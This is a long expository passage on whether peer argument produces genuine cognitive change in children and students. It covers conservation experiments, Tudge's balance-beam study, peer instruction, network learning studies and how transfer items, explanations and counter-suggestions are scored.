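The least advanced children also failed to gain from partners at the top level, who knew what to do. Mugny and Doise found that in these pairs the advanced child tended to build the village alone and ignore the other's remarks. The less advanced child watched a correct village being built and could have copied it, but a week later she was no better. Buchs and colleagues add that children did progress when the more advanced partner allowed some negotiation. The adult who demonstrated a correct village had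 more lasting success, but he kept asking for the child's opinion, which the expert six-year-olds evidently didn't do. So a right answer can help a child at this level if someone involves her in it.

Two wrong answers can conflict in the conservation task as well. In a Geneva experiment from 1976 that Weinstein recounts, an adult laid two equal rulers side by side and then pushed one forward. Non-conserving children typically pointed to the end that stuck out and said this ruler was now longer. The adult pointed to the opposite end and said the other ruler was longer. Other children heard an adult give the right answer with an explanation, and a control group watched the rulers move without hearing any objection. Both groups that heard an objection improved on an immediate and a delayed post-test, but the control group didn't.

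The best-known version with two children is Ames and Murray's *When Two Wrongs Make a Right* (1982). Non-conservers who gave opposite wrong answers worked together, and some of them came to conserve. Buchs and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a conflict with a real partner helped more than a purely cognitive one. But Tudge (1992) notes in *Processes and consequences of peer collaboration* that Perret-Clermont (1980) and Russell (1982), among others, found no benefit from pairing non-conservers. Smith and Murray suggested that the difference depends on how sure the children are. In their data, non-conservers improved if they were convinced that their wrong answer had to be true, but not otherwise.

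### Can a child reach the right answer by elimination?

The conservation task allows only a few answers, which already made repeated questions a problem and also weakens the argument from wrong partners. If Nora says that the tall glass has more and her partner says that the short one does, the only answer left is "the same", which is both correct and the obvious compromise. Two children who only want to end the quarrel can therefore reach the right answer through compliance, by agreeing that neither glass has more.

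The control group in the ruler experiment doesn't deal with this, because nobody questioned those children's answers. The explanations help somewhat, since most of the reasons the children gave were new, according to Weinstein. A child who reaches an answer by elimination doesn't get a reason for it. A simple additional check would be to include some glasses that really hold different amounts. A child who has learned only that "the same" is the safe answer should get those wrong.

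Elimination is less of a threat in the village task. The more likely objection there is that the children who improved were already close to the right answer. A child at the middle level has one relation left to correct, and almost any extra attention to the problem might be enough. The intermediate children in New York could also solve part of their test already, but those who worked alone went only from 2.20 to 2.40, and those who watched went down slightly. So being close to the answer wasn't enough without a partner, at least in conservation. It may still have been necessary, in which case the partner prompted the last step of a change that was already under way.

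Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner (2000), in *Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!*, tested older students, 30 low-achieving tenth-graders, on comparing decimal fractions and worked out which faulty rule each of them used. One student might think that more digits make a bigger number, so that 0.125 is more than 0.3, while another thinks that fewer digits do. The researchers formed pairs with different faulty rules, pairs with the same faulty rule, and pairs with one student who was right. The pairs then worked on a task designed to bring out their disagreements, and two days later each student answered a similar questionnaire alone.

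In all seven pairs whose members had different faulty rules, at least one student now used the right rule. No student changed in the pairs that shared a faulty rule. In the four pairs that included a competent student, only one of the wrong partners came to use the right rule. The title's claim seems to follow from these results, and the researchers confirmed the effect with 72 more students.

The comparison with competent partners is weaker than it looks, because a pair with two wrong students has two chances to produce a right one, while a pair with a competent student has only one. Counting students instead of pairs, at least 7 of the 14 with wrong partners improved, compared with 1 of the 4 with competent partners. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 38% of the time. The contrast with pairs who shared a faulty rule, which isolates disagreement, is much firmer.

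When two students disagree about which of two unequal decimals is larger, one of them must be right about that comparison, even if for a bad reason and without knowing the correct rule. The students could also test their ideas with a calculator, and Schwarz and colleagues list this kind of testing among the conditions for the effect. The disagreement may have mattered mainly because it gave them a reason to check, which two students with the same faulty rule would not have had.

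### When the worse answer wins

If two children can talk each other into a better answer, they can presumably also talk each other into a worse one. Most early studies found little sign of this. In 1973 Silverman and Geiringer had conservers and non-conservers agree on joint answers. Some conservers gave in to their partners but returned to the right answer when tested alone, as we would expect if they had only complied. Rosenthal and Zimmerman did find that conservers got worse after watching an adult give wrong answers, but only on the problems the adult had answered. Robert and Charbonneau later found such reversals only while an adult experimenter was present.

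Tudge found declines that lasted. He tested 162 children aged 5 to 9 at a school in Ithaca, New York, on a balance beam with weights at various distances from the centre. Each child predicted which side would tip if the experimenter removed the supports, and explained why. The experimenter never removed them, so the children never found out whether they were right. From their answers to 14 problems, Tudge worked out which rule each child was using. Some looked only at the number of weights. Somewhat more advanced children also used distance, but only when the weights were equal. The most advanced in the sample knew that distance could matter even when the weights were unequal, but had to guess at the result. None of the children knew to multiply weight by distance.

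Each child then worked either alone or with a partner whose rule was the same, better or worse. Pairs who made different predictions had to discuss them and agree. Every child took two more tests alone, the first a few days later and the second at least four weeks after that. On a scale where each step is one rule, children with a more advanced partner rose from an average of 2.42 to 3.11 by the last test. Children with a less advanced partner fell from 4.29 to 3.65. Those who had worked alone averaged 3.00 at both the start and the end, and those whose partner had started with the same rule declined slightly, but not significantly.

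Part of the decline might be regression to the mean rather than an effect of the partner. A child who does unusually well on one test will tend to do less well on the next, and the more advanced partners were by definition children who had done well. Among children who started with the most advanced rule, three of the eight who worked with a less advanced partner fell back, as did four of the eight who worked alone. When Tudge left out the children at both ends of the scale, the decline was significant at the first post-test but not at the second, with only nine children left in the group.

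A narrower comparison provides stronger evidence. In twelve pairs, a child who used distance to settle ties worked with a child who ignored distance. The child with the better rule regressed in seven of these pairs, while none of the eight children who used that rule and worked alone did. A difference at least this large in that direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Tudge also distinguished children who accepted their partner's reasoning from those who did not. Accepting it meant hearing the reasoning and then using it in their own predictions and explanations. Children did not qualify if they gave way only to get on to the next problem or because they saw no hope of winning. Among the more advanced partners, the nine who accepted worse reasoning were still 1.33 rules below their starting level at the last test, while the eight who hadn't accepted it were slightly above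 theirs. Among the less advanced partners, the ten who accepted better reasoning gained 1.10 rules and the other nine gained 0.22. Acceptance wasn't random, so the children who were persuaded may have been less sure of their rule to begin with. But if the decline among the more advanced partners came only from lucky first scores, it should also have appeared in those who hadn't accepted the worse reasoning.

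Tudge's explanation for why earlier studies missed this is that conservers are usually certain of their answer, so when a conserver is paired with a non-conserver, the child who is right is also the more confident. A non-conserver who improves may therefore be deferring to the partner's confidence and not following the argument. The balance beam partly separates these two possibilities, because some rules always give a definite prediction and others leave the child guessing. In all six pairs where the better rule was definite and the worse one involved guessing, the less advanced child improved and the other didn't decline. But confidence can't be the whole explanation. If it were, more advanced children who had to guess should have declined when their partner had a worse but definite rule. In the twelve pairs of that kind, the more advanced child declined in five and the less advanced one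 improved in six.

Science lessons may be especially prone to this kind of failure, because many pupils arrive with the same mistaken idea. Levin and Druyan (1993) described such a case in their paper on science misconceptions, *When Sociocognitive Transaction among Peers Fails*.

The children whose performance declined pass most of the tests for genuine change. More than a month after the discussion, they still used the worse rule when alone and gave reasons for it. Many of them probably did undergo a cognitive change by the definition used here, since a child can understand how to count weights and ignore distance. But because the new rule is worse than the old one, it can't have lasted because the children understood the balance beam better.

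The same process could make a correct rule last. Accepting a partner's reasoning moved children down about as far as it moved them up, and the two changes were equally stable. If children had improved because they saw that distance matters, one would expect persuasion to work much better upward than downward. Tudge's figures are too small to rule out some difference, but they don't support the idea that a gain shows understanding merely because it lasted.

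The lack of feedback probably matters here. The experimenter accepted every agreed answer in silence, and Tudge points out that a child may take an adult's silence as approval. In another of his studies, children who received feedback on similar problems showed no decline. A child may forget an answer or lose faith in it over four weeks, but the delay itself gives her no evidence against it, and few of these children would have come across a balance beam in the meantime.

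## Transfer items

A delay before retesting does not by itself reliably show whether a child understands an answer or just remembers it. Nora could remember Sam's answer about the juice for a month, just as some of the children in Tudge's balance beam study kept a bad rule. A researcher can keep her from relying on that memory by giving her a problem that she and Sam never discussed.

A transfer item is a new problem that requires the same idea as the discussed problem but can't be solved by repeating the earlier answer. A child who understood the discussed problem may fail the new one if it requires a different idea, and a child who understood nothing may pass if the answer is the same. Psychologists call transfer near when the materials and procedure stay much the same, and distant when the problems share little except the idea.

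Conservation is an awkward subject for such items, because the right answer to nearly every standard problem is "the same".

### Five problems for Nora

Suppose that a tester sees Nora alone a week after the argument and gives her these problems, starting with the one she already knows.

| What the tester does | What a pass adds | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pours the juice into the tall glass again | Nora gives the right answer without Sam | She remembers the answer |
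| Pours the juice into a wide, shallow dish | Her answer isn't tied to the tall glass | She has learned to say "the same" about juice |
| Rolls one of two equal clay balls into a sausage | Her answer isn't tied to liquids | She has learned to say "the same" whenever an adult changes how something looks |
| Spreads out one of two equal rows of counters | Her answer covers number as well as amount | The same habit, or she knew this before she met Sam |
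| Rolls the smaller of two unequal clay balls into a long sausage | She isn't repeating "the same" | She guessed between the two pieces |

The ordinary clay problem is still useful, since Nora will probably fail it if she merely took Sam's word about juice. But if she concluded from the argument that adults who pour, roll and spread things always want to hear "the same", she will pass the first four problems without understanding any of them.

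Only the last problem fully meets the definition, because each way of thinking leads to a different answer. If Nora judges by length, she picks the sausage. If she answers from habit, she says "the same". If she understands that rolling adds no clay, she picks the ball. She has to remember which ball was bigger at the start, but a child who judges by appearance wouldn't think that still mattered. With a few problems of this kind, a child would be unlikely to get them all right by guessing.

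The tester also needs to know how Nora would have done on these problems before she met Sam. Children usually conserve number earlier than amount, so a child who fails with juice may already pass with counters, and her pass at the post-test would not be a result of the argument. Testing her on all the problems beforehand would show this, but it would also give her practice. The alternative is to give the new problems only at the end, to both her group and a comparison group, and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar at the start.

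### Gains that spread to other kinds of conservation

In Piaget's account, each stage of development brings a set of abilities that depend on one another, so his followers expected a child's real gains with juice to extend to clay. Glachan (1983), in *Peer interaction*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton, lists four things that Piagetians required of a new conserver. The child had to explain the answer, give it again later, keep to it against a counter-suggestion and extend it to related materials not covered in training. Glachan calls the last requirement critical, because a child who meets it must have acquired more than a set of specific responses.

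The Geneva group reported that its gains met this requirement. The main source is Perret-Clermont's *Social interaction and cognitive development in children* (1980), published in French a year earlier. According to Glachan, she found that children who came to conserve after working with peers also improved on other conservation problems. Mugny and Doise cite the spread to related notions and the stability of the gains as evidence that the children had restructured their reasoning. In their 2004 overview, *Des psychologues sociaux étudient l'apprentissage*, Perret-Clermont and Carugati write that children often successfully used what they had built in the interaction with other materials and in other situations. They conclude that the children had constructed a general rule that didn't depend on the situation.

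That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. Some children improved only on the problem they had discussed, and they are the most likely to have been deferring or imitating. A child could also have learned the rule "say that it's the same", which gives the right answer on any standard conservation problem. Perret-Clermont's evidence that children gave new arguments makes this explanation less likely, but success on the other problems can't rule it out unless some of them had a different answer.

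American experiments from the same decade had similar results. Frank Murray found in 1972 that non-conservers who had reached agreement with two conservers later solved new and parallel problems. Silverman and Stone (1972) and Silverman and Geiringer (1973) paired one non-conserver with one conserver, so that no majority could impose its view, and also found gains on untrained conservation problems.

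Yet children who had only watched someone else answer also showed transfer. Glachan counts five such studies, including Botvin and Murray's. He doubts that these children had understood much, because all the new problems closely resembled the ones they had watched, and a child can carry a response over to a similar situation without grasping the principle. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to children who had argued with a partner, since the new problems in those experiments were mostly other conservation problems. So transfer doesn't show that Nora needed an argument to acquire whatever understanding she has.

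Glachan's experiments used a puzzle that suits the definition better. In the Tower of Hanoi, a child moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves. Glachan also gave children a car game that looked different but had the same underlying structure. A child who has memorised which disc goes where can't repeat the moves with cars, and no single word solves both puzzles. Across several experiments, children were tested without a partner to follow. Those who had worked together in structured situations were better than those who had worked alone at forming a clear strategy and at applying their understanding to parallel problems.

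### A second question in the lecture hall

University lecturers face Nora's problem on a larger scale. In peer instruction, a method the physicist Eric Mazur popularised, students answer a multiple-choice question alone, discuss it with their neighbours, and then answer it again. Scores almost always go up. Tullis and Goldstone (*Cognitive Research: Principles and Implications*) cite introductory computing courses in which students did better after the discussion on 70 of 71 questions. But scores would also rise if the students who didn't know the answer copied those who did.

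*Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2009) added a transfer item to separate genuine cognitive change from compliance. After the second vote, students in an undergraduate genetics course answered another question on the same concept, this time alone. According to Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73*, the study involved 350 students at the University of Colorado Boulder.

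For example, suppose students discuss how likely two carriers of a recessive disease are to have an affected child, which is one in four. The new question might be about a carrier and a person who has the disease, for whom the answer is one in two. A student who now understands how the parents' genes combine can work this out, but a student who switched to "one in four" because a confident neighbour chose it has learned nothing that helps with the new question.

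Smith and colleagues concluded that discussion improves understanding and does more than pass on the right answer. Their most striking evidence is that 44% of the students who were wrong both before and after the discussion answered the new question correctly, significantly more than guessing would produce. These students hadn't copied the right answer to the discussed question, because they never gave it. A researcher who looked only at the two votes on that question would have recorded no change in any of them.

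Guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a student who doesn't understand a concept can often rule out one or two of the options, and a student who was wrong about one question may have got the other right without talking to anyone. A better baseline is how such students do on the new question when they see it first. A lecturer could find out by swapping the two questions for half the class, which would also show whether one of them was easier.

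Besides talking to their neighbours, the students had longer to think and had worked on the concept twice by the time they reached the new question. A class that thought in silence for the same few minutes before voting again would be the closest equivalent of the children who worked alone in the Geneva and New York experiments. Without such a class, the results on the new question are good evidence that many students had something more useful than a copied answer, but weaker evidence that they got it from their neighbours.

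Smith and colleagues also concluded that discussion helps when nobody in the group knows the answer at the start. If so, these groups are the university counterpart of two children who are both wrong. But a lecturer who doesn't record who talked to whom can only estimate how many such groups there were, and has to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose that 30% of a class is right at first and that students form groups of three at random. About 34% of the groups (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) will start with nobody right. If everyone in the other groups learns the concept perfectly, 66% of the class will get the new question right. If everyone in the remaining groups guesses among four options, a quarter of them will also be right, bringing the total to about 74%. In this example, only a score clearly above 74% would mean that students had learned something in groups where nobody knew the answer.

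Students don't sit next to each other at random. If students of similar ability sit together, more groups have nobody who knows the answer, which makes a high score on the new question even more impressive. If the strong students are spread evenly round the room, there are fewer such groups and a high score is less impressive. Students can also overhear the row behind them.

A follow-up addressed another rival explanation, that students would learn as much from the lecturer. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning from In-Class Concept Questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011) compared discussion, an explanation by the instructor, and discussion followed by an explanation. The combination raised average performance substantially more than either part alone, and students at all levels of ability benefited. The strongest students gained nothing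 from the explanation alone. Discussion therefore seems to add something that a clear expert explanation does not, although students who had both presumably also spent longer on each concept.

### Right answers without better reasoning

Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, let people see only others' answers, whereas students in a lecture hall also exchange reasons. They ran five sessions with 20 people each, who sat at separate computers and worked on three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and participants had to say how long it took to cover half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the right answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day. In another, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat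 costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. In the third, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and participants had to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is also five minutes, since each machine makes one widget in that time.

Participants answered each question five times in a row. They gave their first answer without seeing anyone else's, and from the second attempt on they saw the answers of their neighbours in a computer network. They earned money for every correct answer, but nobody told them which answers were correct. In one session, the 20 participants had no network and never saw anyone else's answers. The other four sessions each used a different network: one where everybody saw everybody's answers, one with random links, one with links through a few well-connected people, and one with tight clusters.

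In three of the four networks, performance improved significantly more from the first attempt at a question to the last than it did in the session without a network. The exception was the clustered network, perhaps because it had too few links between clusters for right answers to spread. Across all four networks, people who were fewer steps away from everyone else tended to get more answers right by the end (r = 0.38).

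Everyone answered each new question alone at first. If people had learned from their neighbours to distrust the answer that comes easily, their first answers should have improved from question to question. But performance never rose significantly from one question to the next, and no network group improved significantly more than the people who had seen nobody's answers. In the University of Oregon's *Brain Drain*, one of the researchers says that people "defaulted back to the intuitive strategy" on every later question.

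This is the clearest available example of right answers spreading without reasoning improving. In a single session, the same people improved on a question when they could see others' answers, then started the next question no better than before. The session without a network shows what reconsidering a question does on its own. The participants also had a financial incentive to learn. A researcher who scored only the final attempts would have concluded that most of the networks had made people better at these problems.

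It is less clear that the participants failed to understand the answers they adopted. The three questions share no principle except that the obvious answer is wrong, and Rahwan and colleagues themselves say that no trick carries over from one to the next. Understanding why the lily pads need 47 days doesn't help someone work out the price of a ball, except perhaps by teaching them to be careful. A near transfer item would have kept the idea and changed the numbers. For example, if the number of people who have heard a rumour triples every day and the whole town has heard it by day 30, when had a third of the town heard it? A participant who understood the lily pad question would say day 29, while one who had copied "47" might well say day 10.

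There is some reason to think that many participants did understand. The tempting wrong answer to questions like these is usually the most common one at first, so people who simply followed the majority would have spread mistakes. Instead, the right answers spread, although nobody had marked them as right. An answer such as 47 is easy to check once you see it, and some people must have checked it or at least noticed that it made sense. Rahwan and colleagues describe the participants as recognising the correct answers, which involves more than copying them.

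The experiment also had only 20 people in each network and three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in carefulness.

The results from the genetics students and the network participants are therefore compatible. The students heard reasons and then answered a question that needed the same concept, whereas the network participants saw only answers and then faced a question that needed a different one. Either difference could explain the contrast, and an experiment would have to vary them separately to show which matters more. *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* (Derex and Boyd, 2018) describes an intermediate case, in which a general rule connected a set of unfamiliar problems. People who learned from others needed more evidence before they inferred the rule, which fits the idea that a visible answer makes people think less.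 But seeing what others had done also helped people find the rule, and as the title indicates, social information could lead to better understanding.

### When a transfer item gives the wrong verdict

A child can understand the problem they discussed and still fail a distant item, and Piaget's findings explain why. Children typically know by the age of 6 or 7 that a ball of clay still contains the same amount after someone has rolled it into a sausage. They don't usually accept that it weighs the same until 9 or 10, or that it takes up the same volume until 11 or 12. Piaget called this unevenness horizontal décalage. If Nora passes the juice and clay items but says the sausage is heavier than the ball, she is doing what most children her age do, including those who came to conserve without any help.

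A task can become harder even when the materials and the idea being tested stay the same. In an experiment that George Baylor described in 1975, children aged five to ten put seven sticks in order of length. They found this much harder when they could see only two sticks at a time. Arranging seven identical-looking cubes by weight was also much harder. If either of the harder versions were used as a transfer item, many children who could order the sticks when all seven were visible would fail it.

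The psychologist Robert Gagné saw this as a reason to reject the whole requirement. He argued that because the conservations of number, length, weight and area develop at different times, it is unreasonable to demand that a child who has just acquired one should show the others. Glachan doesn't go that far, but he reports that researchers who accepted the requirement never agreed on how much transfer to expect, and that each used a different measure. This affects any comparison of their results, because a study with a lenient measure will find more cognitive change than a study with a strict one, even if the children are identical.

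Children who learned to conserve on their own could provide a standard for judging transfer. Suppose that 70% of the six-year-olds who already conserve liquid also pass the clay problem, and 5% pass the weight problem. If about 70% of the newly successful children pass the clay problem, their learning transfers as far as that of children who learned on their own, and failing the weight problem shouldn't count against them. If only 20% pass the clay problem, many of them have probably learned something narrower.

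Passing a transfer item can also mislead, and not only when a child habitually says "the same". The item may be easier than the problem it follows. Sinha and Walkerdine (1977) gave children a version of the juice task with a toy horse that liked a lot to drink and a toy dog that liked only a little. The experimenter poured the dog's smaller drink into a tall, narrow beaker, so that it stood higher than the horse's, and asked the children to give the animals their drinks. Seventy per cent of the children, who were three and a half or four years old, got it right, though none of them could conserve in the standard test. The item has the advantage that no child could pass by saying "the same", because the amounts were unequal from the start. But a researcher who used it to test Nora after her argument with Sam should expect her to pass even if she had learned nothing.

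McGarrigle and Donaldson showed in 1975 that a small change in procedure can alter a task's difficulty. Children aged four to six watched two equal rows of counters. When an adult deliberately lengthened one row, many said the numbers were now different. When a "naughty teddy" disturbed the row, apparently by accident, far more answered correctly. The counters and the question were the same in both versions. If an adult moves the counters in the pre-test and a teddy moves them in the post-test, children will seem to have made progress even if they never worked with a partner.

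Older pupils can fail a new problem because they too readily apply what they have just learned. Perret-Clermont and Carugati recount a study by Säljö and Wyndhamn (1993) in which 15- and 16-year-olds who were good at mathematics had to work out the postage for a letter during a lesson. They had the post office's table of rates in front of them and only needed to look up the price. But they had recently studied proportions and expected a classroom problem to require them, and they were unable to use the table. They had misjudged which skill the problem required, so their mistake doesn't show that they misunderstood proportions or that they couldn't read a table.

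## The quality of explanations

Even if Nora solves a new problem, her answer doesn't show how she reached it, so testers usually ask her why. Many researchers score the reply against a short list of acceptable arguments. Weinstein counted a right answer only if it came with one of three kinds of acceptable reason. In most of the examples below, the experimenter has rolled a ball of play dough into a "hot dog".

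| Kind of reason | A child's sentence | Does the answer count? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, or invariant quantity | "You didn't add or take anything away, so they're still both the same" | Yes |
| Reversibility | "If you roll the hot dog back it is the same as the ball" | Yes |
| Compensation | "The hot dog is longer, but it's also skinnier than the ball" | Yes |
| Appearance | "They look the same" | No |
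| Authority | "My teacher said so" | No |

The three accepted arguments aren't equally good. If nobody has added or removed any dough, the amount has to be the same. But being able to undo a change doesn't prove that the amount stayed the same in between, since a stretched rubber band also goes back to its original length but really was longer while stretched. A child who says that the hot dog is longer but skinnier has noticed two changes, but she doesn't know that they cancel out exactly and could hardly judge that by eye. Scorers accept these arguments anyway, because a six-year-old who offers one is no longer judging by length alone.

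How a researcher combines answers and reasons can change the result. Weinstein's six problems came from a test kit that Goldschmid and Bentler published in 1968. *The Effects of Interaction with Conserving Adults and Peers* (Smith, 1976) describes Murray's 1972 study, which used the same kit and gave separate credit for the answer and the reason, for a maximum of 12. A child who said "the same" six times and could never say why would score six out of 12 with Murray and zero out of six with Weinstein. Perret-Clermont objected that Murray's averages didn't show whether the children had gained good reasons or only right answers.

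### Reasons the partner never gave

A child who gives a good reason may be repeating a partner's, and she earns the point whether or not she understands it. The Geneva researchers therefore looked for stronger evidence, an argument that the child had neither given before nor heard from a partner. In the 1975 experiment with liquids by Doise, Mugny and Perret-Clermont, more than half of the children who came to conserve used at least one argument that had not come up during the interaction. They can't have been repeating their partners when they gave those arguments.

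Weinstein and Bearison applied the same criterion to the New York children. According to Weinstein's dissertation, 29 of the 40 children who had a partner gave at least one new explanation at the post-test, compared with 5 of the 20 observers. New explanations made up 31% of the partnered children's responses and 4% of the observers'.

The gap between 31% and 4% is partly due to Weinstein calculating the percentages from all post-test problems, including those the child got wrong, and the observers got most of theirs wrong. Going by the average scores, the children with partners passed about 170 of their 240 problems and the observers about 23 of their 120. The new explanations come to roughly 44% and 22% of the problems passed. This difference is much smaller, and the observers' figure rests on only five explanations. The more convincing result is that 15 of the 20 non-conservers with partners,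 who had given almost no acceptable reasons at the pre-test, now gave one that nobody in their pair had used.

Some of the explanations that seemed new may have been shown during the session but not said aloud. Weinstein worked from sound recordings, and the children were allowed to handle the materials. A child who silently rolled the hot dog back into a ball would have shown her partner the reversibility argument without leaving any trace on the tape. About two thirds of the new explanations were reversibility arguments. The observers saw the same handling and never gave a new reversibility argument, but this is only weak evidence against the possibility because they gave so few acceptable reasons of any sort.

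To apply the criterion properly, a researcher needs the child's exact words at the pre-test and post-test, and a film of the whole interaction that covers both the partner and what the experimenter says and does. Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as "new". If Sam says that nobody added any juice and Nora later says that nobody took any clay away, she is making the same argument in a new sentence about a new material. The people who compare the records shouldn't know which group a child belonged to. In New York one of the two scorers was the experimenter, although they agreed on at least 97% of a sample.

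The researcher also needs to know how often children give a new reason without any interaction. A child who already understands conservation may say "nobody added any" one week and "you can pour it back" the next, because both are true. Weinstein left the children who had worked alone out of this analysis. They could have supplied a baseline, but so few of them improved that children who could already conserve and took the test twice might supply a better one.

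James Russell's 1982 work on conservation in pairs raises the related question of whether a child adopts only the partner's answer or also the justification. If Nora adopted only Sam's answer, she should have no good reason for it, but if she also adopted his justification, her reason should match his.

Smith's experiment varied the reasons that children heard. Each non-conserver worked with two conservers, either adults or children, whose explanations used identity, reversibility or compensation. About a week later the non-conservers had improved, and their scores did not depend on which explanation they had heard. In their own explanations, they used identity more often than the other two arguments. If they had mainly been repeating what they heard, the three arguments should have appeared about equally often, provided that equal numbers had heard each. But the identity argument ("you didn't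 add any") is the easiest of the three to say, so children may have remembered it best.

Silverman and Stone's 1972 results look more like imitation. Their non-conservers, who had argued with a conserver, kept the right answer for a month, but there was only one case of a child giving an argument that the partner hadn't already used. This doesn't prove copying, because scorers accept only three arguments, and a partner who uses all three leaves nothing new to say. Weinstein's children had partners who were often wrong, so they probably heard fewer good arguments and had more chance to give a new one. Repeating a partner's argument is therefore only weak evidence of imitation, though giving a new one is good evidence against it.

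### Counter-suggestion

A tester can also see how Nora responds to disagreement. Suppose she has said that the two glasses hold the same amount because nobody added any juice. The tester then mentions another girl, who said there was more in the tall glass because the juice came up higher, and asks whether that girl was right. Nora says no. The tester asks how she knows, and she says, "It's only higher because the glass is thin." The tester notes whether she has kept her answer, kept her reason, and dealt with the point about height.

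If a child thinks that the tall glass has more, the tester tells the child that a girl who isn't there said the amounts were the same because nobody had added anything. The tester then watches whether the child uses her argument at all.

The tester attributes the objection to another child so that the child being tested will judge the argument rather than defer to an adult, but this doesn't always work. *La construction sociale de l'intersubjectivité entre adulte et enfant* (Grossen, 1988) examines filmed interviews in which Swiss children answered questions about syrup in different glasses. One non-conserver, Valériane, agreed that the other child was right. When the experimenter asked how she knew, she replied, "Because you said so." Véronique, also a non-conserver, rejected the correct view, then wanted to know the other child's name and suggested two boys from her class. A girl who had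 given the wrong answer in an earlier test recognised the objection and said, "That was me!"

Véronique resisted the right answer, so a child can resist without understanding conservation. If Nora resists the wrong answer, she may understand why it is wrong, or she may be stubborn and would have defended any answer she had just given. Or she may be confident for a reason unrelated to the juice, for example because Sam is usually right.

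What she says next helps to separate these possibilities. A stubborn child can repeat "it's the same", and a child who trusts Sam can say that he told her so, but explaining why the juice stands higher takes some grasp of the problem. A tester could also challenge Nora on something she gets wrong, such as whether the clay sausage weighs the same as the ball, and offer a good reason for the right answer. If she refuses to change her mind there as well, her resistance over the juice is weaker evidence, but it still counts, because children can be sincerely convinced of a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another.

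Giving way is no easier to interpret. Nora's understanding may have been too fragile to withstand the objection, or she may have thought it rude to tell an adult that somebody else was wrong.

### Whether a bare answer should count

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a child should have to give a reason for an answer. Charles Brainerd argued in 1973 that a correct answer should be enough. A child may know that the amount stays the same without being able to say why, just as most adults can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without stating the rule. A tester who insists on a reason will fail such a child and conclude that children come to understand conservation later than they do.

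Goldschmid and Bentler had already taken a similar view when they separated answers from explanations in their kit. Sinclaire-Harding, Miserez and colleagues (2013), in *Argumentation in the Piagetian clinical interview*, see this as a pivotal break with Piaget, who held that only the explanation separates understanding from mere belief. Answers and explanations were each very consistent across problems, with reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.95. But consistency can't settle the dispute, because a child who answers "the same" to every problem is perfectly consistent.

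That child is the main worry for those who want children to give reasons. Lucky guessing is a smaller worry, because a child who chooses at random between "this one", "that one" and "the same" will get all six problems right only about once in 729 attempts.

The two sides disagreed about experiments, such as McGarrigle and Donaldson's naughty teddy, in which many more children than usual gave the right answer. Light and colleagues published another in 1979, in which pairs of children were about to race each other at putting equal numbers of shells into a tray. Once the children had agreed that their two glasses held equal amounts, the experimenter pretended to notice that one glass was chipped and poured its shells into a wider one. 70% of the children said that the amounts were still the same, compared with 5% when the experimenter poured the shells without an excuse. McGarrigle and Donaldson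 thought that the standard test had underestimated what children understood. Light and colleagues pointed out that children might just as well be passing the new versions without understanding.

Parrat-Dayan and Bovet tested this in 1982 by adding the missing questions one stage at a time. First, a clumsy toy bear disturbed a row of counters, and 23 of 39 children said that the numbers were still equal. They did not have to give a reason. A toy monkey then asked those 23 for their reasons and offered an opposing view, and 13 kept their answer. When the experimenter gave those 13 the standard test, only 4 answered correctly throughout.

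Parrat-Dayan and Bovet concluded that some of the early right answers were false passes. In their view, the children had ignored the rearranged counters because they wanted to get on with the game. Donaldson's explanation for this kind of decline was that a child may take a request for reasons as a hint that her answer is wrong. The fall from 23 to 13 fits both explanations. Because the monkey asked for reasons and raised objections in the same stage, it isn't clear which changed the children's minds. Another group, whom the monkey only asked to repeat their answer, would have helped.

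Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie repeated the teddy experiment in 1983. Judged by their answers alone, 80% of the children passed when the teddy moved the counters and 34% when an adult did. When the researchers counted only answers with an adequate reason, the difference was no longer significant. Donaldson disputed this analysis because very few children in either version gave an adequate reason, which left little room for a difference to show.

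Which mistake matters more depends on the research question. Someone who wants to know at what age children understand conservation should worry about failing children who understand it but can't explain it, and Brainerd's case is strong there. But a researcher who wants to know whether the argument changed Nora's reasoning should worry more about false passes, because if she gives no explanation, she could easily be repeating Sam's answer. Transfer items with unequal amounts would reduce that risk without requiring an explanation.

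Requiring reasons can also favour one group over another. Weinstein's pairs spent a session explaining their answers to each other while the observers sat in silence, and every point on the post-test then depended on an explanation. Some of the pairs' lead over the observers may come from practice at explaining. Practice probably isn't the main cause, because the children who worked alone presumably also had to give the experimenter their reasons, and they gained nothing. Separate scores for answers and reasons would show how large the effect of practice was.

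### A reason is part of a conversation

Brainerd and Piaget disagreed about whether a child needs to give a reason, but both treated a good reason as a sign of how the child thinks. Grossen questions this. A child explains herself to an adult who chose the problem, knows the answer and decides which reasons are acceptable, so her explanation depends partly on what she thinks the adult wants.

At school, teachers usually confirm a right answer or move on, and a further question often means that something was wrong. Testers try to stay neutral by asking "How do you know?" after every answer, without saying whether it was right. A child who sees the tester as a kind of teacher may reasonably conclude that she has made a mistake.

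Some children also take the question "How do you know?" literally. When an experimenter asked Maryline how she knew that there was more syrup, she said that she was thinking in her head, and then that there was a picture in her head. Paola, who had correctly said that the amounts were the same, explained that her teacher had taught them that. Cinzia, who had got it wrong, said that her mother and father had told her. Pierre-Cédric said that he had seen it. These replies are sensible because they say where the knowledge came from, but none gives the logical argument the tester wanted. Paola would get no point for hers. She may have been deferring to her teacher, or she may have understood the problem and taken the question literally.

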